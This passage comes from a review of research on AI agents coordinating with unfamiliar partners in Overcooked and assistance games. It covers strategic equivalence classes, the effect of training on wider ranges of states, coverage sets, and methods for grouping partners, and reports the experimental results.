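Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested this in the five standard kitchens. In each kitchen, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten whose practice games started from a wider range of states. To find these states, they paired the agents with one another, recorded the games and kept every tenth state. They repeated this throughout training. The agents still practised only with themselves, and for the same total time.

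The researchers then compared each agent's score with the partner it had trained with (self-play) to its score with partners trained separately (cross-play). The gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Cross-play score, ordinary training | Cross-play score, wider states | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, wider states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
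| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

The gap understates the improvement in the Ring, because the self-play score also rose, from 214 to 269. With separately trained partners, the agents that started from a wider range of states did almost as well as the ordinary agents did with their own partners. None of these pairings failed completely, whereas some pairings of ordinary agents delivered almost nothing.

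It isn't clear how much of the remaining gap of 71 comes from conflicting conventions. Some agents in this group had found faster routines than others, so part of the gap may come from pairing fast agents with slow ones. The extra starting states also came from games among the same ten agents that the researchers later tested together, so they might help less with partners from outside that group.

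These results support the view that most failures in Overcooked don't come from missing conventions. Gessler and colleagues give much the same reason as *Who Needs to Know?* does, which is that two agents who can see everything and plan well fail only when they choose plans that clash immediately. Gessler and colleagues tested the full game, in which the cooks make and serve soup, so the single class in the 11-step Ring may not carry over to it.

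The experiment also shows why agents can fail even when there is only one class and they need to know very little about each other. In self-play, an agent learns only about the states that it and its copy reach, so it may not learn the best responses. It can end up like an X who copies *a* correctly but has never seen *b*.

Gessler and colleagues isolated this problem in a toy game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, one for each animal, and Bob can tell which animal it was from whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even. Alice and Bob don't need to agree on anything, yet pairs trained in self-play failed with new partners because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob that practised with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. This training wouldn't work in the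 referential game, where the signals have no fixed meaning, so the guesser has to know the sender's code.

Jha and colleagues found further support in games with people. They trained agents in self-play on a huge variety of generated kitchens, leaving out the five standard ones. In a study with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, these agents scored higher than agents trained in those two kitchens by Strouse and colleagues' method. Agents trained by a third method, which adds randomness to the partner's play during training, scored higher still, but people rated the agents from the varied kitchens as better partners.

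### Kitchens with hidden recipes

If Overcooked is easy to play with strangers because players can see everything, hiding information should make prior knowledge matter more, as it did in Locked-in. Lauffer and colleagues expected this, and said it is why Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, is a harder test of coordination.

Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which the agents see only part of the room and the recipe can change. In one, Test Time Simple, an agent that can see the recipe has to convey it to one that can't, and the pair loses points for serving the wrong dish. Agents trained in ordinary self-play scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with others. Training from a wider range of starting states raised these scores to 161 and −55, still leaving a gap of more than 200 points. The agents had invented private codes, such as putting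 a certain ingredient on the counter, and training from more states couldn't teach them the code of an unfamiliar partner.

Wider training helped more in Demo Cook Simple, another new kitchen, where it raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. The first ingredient the informed cook puts in the pot there already reveals something about the recipe, so the agents depend less on an invented code.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) also found that hidden information often matters less than a benchmark's design suggests. The study examined agents trained together in 37 cooperative tasks, including both versions of Overcooked. Memory improved performance in only 43 per cent of the tasks. In the rest, agents could do just as well by reacting to what they currently saw. The study's measures confirmed that the new Overcooked kitchens place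 different demands on agents than the old ones do.

Strouse and colleagues' method, which had worked well with people in the original kitchens, did poorly in the new ones. In Test Time Simple, agents trained with it scored 35 in self-play and 6 in cross-play. This fits the idea that the earlier success depended on the cooks being able to see everything, although Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small group of training partners and think a larger one might do better.

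## What this means for AI that works with people

Lauffer and colleagues suggest several uses for the classes, though their experiments test none of them. An agent that meets a new partner could focus on identifying the partner's class, and stop once every policy it still considers possible calls for the same responses. Agents that can exchange only a little information could prioritize facts that distinguish one class from another. Designers could settle the classes before a task begins, so that each agent can plan alone.

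The number of classes roughly indicates how much communication this could save. In Locked-in with the view blocked, a cook can identify one of the six classes with three yes-or-no answers. In the 20-step matching game, identifying a class takes 20 such answers, as many as announcing every move.

Settling the classes in advance takes some care. Suppose two agents earn 1 if at least one of them locks the office door, and they have agreed that both will. If each expects the other to lock it, leaving it alone is also a best response. If both leave it alone, the door stays unlocked and they don't earn the 1.

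The agents avoid the problem if each picks a best response that is also in its agreed class. If two agents' agreed plan is an equilibrium, any such pair of choices earns as much as the plan. When one agent switches, the reward stays the same because its old and new policies are both best responses to the same partner. Its class also stays the same, so the other agent can then switch without changing the reward.

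An AI assistant may need to know little about the person it works with. For example, it might be able to order groceries for someone who sometimes buys milk on the way home. Both want exactly one new carton in the fridge tonight, and neither can see what the other has bought until then. The assistant needs to know whether the person will buy milk, but not which shop they use, how they travel or what else they buy, because none of this changes whether it should order. If it could wait until they got home and still order in time, it wouldn't need to know anything in advance.

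### Partners who are people

Lauffer and colleagues computed classes only for partners who play sensibly. They argue that it is fair to assume some rationality in their examples, and that excluding other partners removes unnecessary classes. When the partners are people, excluding them may remove classes that an agent needs.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different models predict people building houses in a Minecraft-based game. Two models that assumed people choose nearly optimal actions finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while the human participants finished 25 per cent. Their prediction errors were 12.2 and 6.9, compared with 1.9 for the best model that imitated recordings of human play. The imitation models built too slowly, but adding some planning brought their pace close to that of the participants.

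Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), when they tried to infer what a partner can do. Their method simulates a plan for each possible set of abilities and finds the plan most like the partner's behaviour. In 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, the players often strayed far from any single plan. The estimates improved substantially when the researchers compared each recording with a variety of plans instead. An estimate of someone's abilities can also carry over to the next task, whereas a strategic equivalence class applies to only one task.

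A looser restriction allows any partner whose policy is a best response to some other player's policy, even if the two policies don't form an equilibrium. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* to search for partners that expose an agent's weaknesses. Without such a rule, the search finds saboteurs, such as a cook who stands in front of the plates. With it, the researchers found a partner who cut one agent's score in the Cramped Room kitchen from 240 to 4.6. In self-play, the agent had learned a routine in which both cooks circle clockwise, but this partner went the other way.

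This failure probably comes more from the agent's narrow training than from a real conflict between conventions. When the same researchers trained agents in that kitchen to be as incompatible as the rule allowed, the agents still scored 240 together. The rule leaves out some human behaviour, because people sometimes do things that aren't a best response to any partner.

An agent with a complete list of classes would still have to find out which one its partner belongs to. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals to Bob, who doesn't know her code. Bob earns 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if he passes. A blind guess has an expected reward of −0.5, so Bob should pass at first. He sees the true number after each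 of the 16 rounds, so he can gradually learn the code.

In many tasks, the agent can't learn about its partner without some loss, so it has to weigh how likely and how bad each mistake would be, as well as which classes its partner might belong to. In the milk example, suppose that having a spare carton carries a penalty of 1 and running out carries a penalty of 4. The assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the person always buys milk and a 30 per cent chance that they never do. The expected penalty is 0.7 for ordering and 1.2 for not ordering, so the assistant should order, even though the more likely class calls for not ordering. Asking the person would be better still if the penalty for interrupting them were less than 0.7.

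### When only the person knows the goal

So far, the assistant has known what the person wants and been unsure only about what they will do. In an *assistance game*, the assistant doesn't know the goal either. Laidlaw and colleagues trace this idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016). The two players share a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the assistant's action $a^R$ and the goal $\theta$, which only the human sees.

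Lauffer and colleagues don't study assistance games, but their model can represent a hidden goal as part of the state that only one player observes, like the colour of the square in the referential game. The person's policy is then a rule for how to act given each possible goal, and the class describes this rule rather than the goal.

Suppose a person knows whether their household needs milk today, but their AI assistant doesn't. One person leaves an empty carton on the counter only when they want more, while another leaves every empty carton there. An assistant that sees a carton can infer that the first person wants milk, but it learns nothing about what the second wants. It has to know which rule a person follows before it can infer today's goal from what they do.

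An assistant often doesn't need to know the whole goal, either. In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, only the person sees the plan of the finished house, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. The assistant can help dig the foundation knowing very little about the plan, but it needs specific details to add the final decorations. As with the classes, the assistant doesn't yet have to tell two plans apart if both call for the same next action.

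Before training their assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the human player that combined imitation with planning. Finding a best response then becomes a single-agent problem, because the model supplies the person's rule and only the goal is hidden. The assistant estimates which type of block belongs in each position, predicts the person's next actions and searches ahead for a good move. This approach avoids having to determine which class the person is in, but the assistant may do poorly with someone who behaves differently from the model.

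With the simulated human, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. People then built the same house alone, with this assistant, with one that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself.

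### Treating similar partners alike

Grouping partners only when their sets of best responses are exactly equal is brittle, because a tiny change in a partner's behaviour can move that partner to another class. In an appendix to *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer and colleagues note that their definitions work for any response function. One alternative is a "Boltzmann" response, in which an agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones. Another accepts any response within a set distance of the best. Lauffer and colleagues leave both to future work.

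Changing the response function isn't enough to remove the brittleness. In the matrix game, where $q$ is the probability that Y plays D, a Boltzmann player X becomes slightly less likely to choose A with every small increase in $q$. If partners had to produce exactly the same response to count as equivalent, every value of $q$ would form its own class, giving infinitely many classes instead of three.

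Tanwisuth and Goodman (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Strategic Representations*, therefore add a tolerance. They cite the definition of strategic equivalence from *Who Needs to Know?* and replace the best-response set with a Boltzmann distribution over the agent's actions:

$$\mathrm{BR}_i^{\tau}(a \mid \pi_{-i}) = \frac{\exp(Q^{\pi_{-i}}(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(Q^{\pi_{-i}}(b)/\tau)}.$$

Here $Q^{\pi_{-i}}(a)$ is the reward the agent expects from action $a$ with that partner, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how often it picks worse actions. Two partners count as equivalent if their distributions, $P$ and $P'$, are close enough:

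$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{P'(a)} \le \varepsilon.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the distributions are identical. The table below shows its values for the matrix game with $\tau = 0.1$.

| Values of $q$ for the two partners | Same strategic equivalence class? | X's probability of playing A | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | No | 55% and 45% | 0.02 |
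| 0.30 and 0.45 | Yes | 98% and 73% | 0.24 |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | No | 98% and 2% | 3.86 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the partners at 0.49 and 0.51 count as equivalent, which makes sense because confusing them does little harm. But the partners at 0.30 and 0.45 no longer count as equivalent, even though A is the only best response to both. The new test can therefore split a class as well as merge partners from different classes.

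It doesn't sort partners into separate groups, either. With the same tolerance, a partner at 0.49 is equivalent to partners at 0.47 and 0.51, but those two aren't equivalent to each other. The result can also depend on which partner comes first in the formula. For partners at 0.30 and 0.45, reversing the order raises the divergence from 0.24 to 0.51.

Tanwisuth and Goodman prove that if the divergence is zero, the agent has the same best actions with both partners, so the partners are strategically equivalent in a one-step game. In a longer game, the best action can be the same with two partners now but differ later, so the draft also proposes comparing partners by their long-term effects.

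The authors describe the paper as a work in progress. Tanwisuth's undated funding proposal, *Alignment as epistemic system governance under compression*, lists a follow-up manuscript on soft classes as in preparation for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The manuscript is meant to include guarantees on how much reward an agent can lose by treating similar partners alike.

### Keeping one good response for each partner

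Another way to relax the theory is to drop the requirement for the whole best-response set. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a coverage set as a collection of policies containing at least one best response to every possible partner. The set is minimal if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In the matrix game, A and B form a minimum coverage set, so two policies cover all three classes.

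In larger games, nobody can list every partner, so Rahman and colleagues approximate the set with an algorithm called L-BRDiv. The designer chooses how many pairs to train, each made up of a partner and a response policy meant for it. The algorithm trains all the pairs together to get as much reward as possible, while requiring each partner to do better with its own response than with any other in the collection, and each response to do better with its own partner than with any other. During training, the algorithm adjusts the penalties for breaking these requirements. The researchers then train a single agent to work with all the partners the algorithm produced.

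Earlier methods searched for policies that did well with their own partners and badly with everyone else's. This can miss useful responses. In one of the researchers' test games, two agents earn 10 points if they meet at corner A or B, and 8 if they meet at C or D. If one goes to A or B and the other to C or D, they still get 6. Because of those 6 points, the earlier methods left some corners out. L-BRDiv requires only that meeting at the same corner earns more, and it was the only method tested that found all four responses.

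Rahman and colleagues compared the resulting agents in four small games, using scripted partners that the agents hadn't met in training. Agents trained with L-BRDiv did significantly better than those trained with two earlier methods in three of the games. In the fourth, where failing to coordinate always earns nothing, one earlier method did slightly better. L-BRDiv doesn't always find every response. In a game with six possible orders for collecting objects, it found four or five. The researchers didn't test the agents with people.

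A coverage set gives an agent a suitable response to every partner, but the agent still has to work out which one to use. In these tests, it did so from the rewards it received over several rounds with the same partner.

### Sorting partners into learned groups

Ni and colleagues address both parts of the problem in Overcooked. They train pairs of cooks, measure how well cooks from different pairs work together, and divide that score by the original pairs' score. If the ratio is close to 1, each cook's own partner is also a good partner for the other cook. The resulting groups come closer to sets of cooks that share a best response, though the researchers describe them as behavioural.

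A low score can also come from poor training, as it often did for self-play agents in the Coordination Ring. Grouping partners by score could therefore separate partners for whom one well-trained policy would be enough.

After forming the groups, Ni and colleagues train a specialist policy for each. During a game, their agent predicts the partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and selects the specialist for the group that matches best. They trained it on ten partners and tested it in seven kitchens with ten others, all of them artificial. When the cooks could see everything, it did at least as well in six of the kitchens as a single agent trained on all ten training partners. When their view was limited, it did so in all seven. Varying the number of groups from two to five made little difference.

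*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, a similar method that groups partners by behaviour, and reports a trial with people. A neural network learns to predict each agent's next actions from a compressed description of how it plays. The researchers group agents with similar descriptions, then train an agent to respond to each group. Grouping by behaviour can separate partners who need the same response, such as cooks who take different but equally convenient routes.

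When the agent meets someone new, it checks which group's predictions best match that person's actions. It always keeps some weight on the other groups in case the person changes strategy. When the researchers replaced an artificial partner halfway through a game, a version without this feature failed to adjust and earned less.

In the human trial, 119 people played a harder version of Overcooked for four minutes with each of three agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two, one of which was a single agent trained on the whole population of partners. People also trusted TALENTS more than that agent and found the teamwork more fluent. With artificial partners, however, TALENTS did worse than the single agent in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have strictly separate jobs. The researchers think TALENTS had practised with too many unskilled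 partners there and so received too little reward to learn from.

This agent and the one from Ni and colleagues both act on the group that fits best, without considering what happens if that group is wrong. In the milk example, an assistant that did the same would not order milk, giving an expected loss of 1.2 instead of 0.7.
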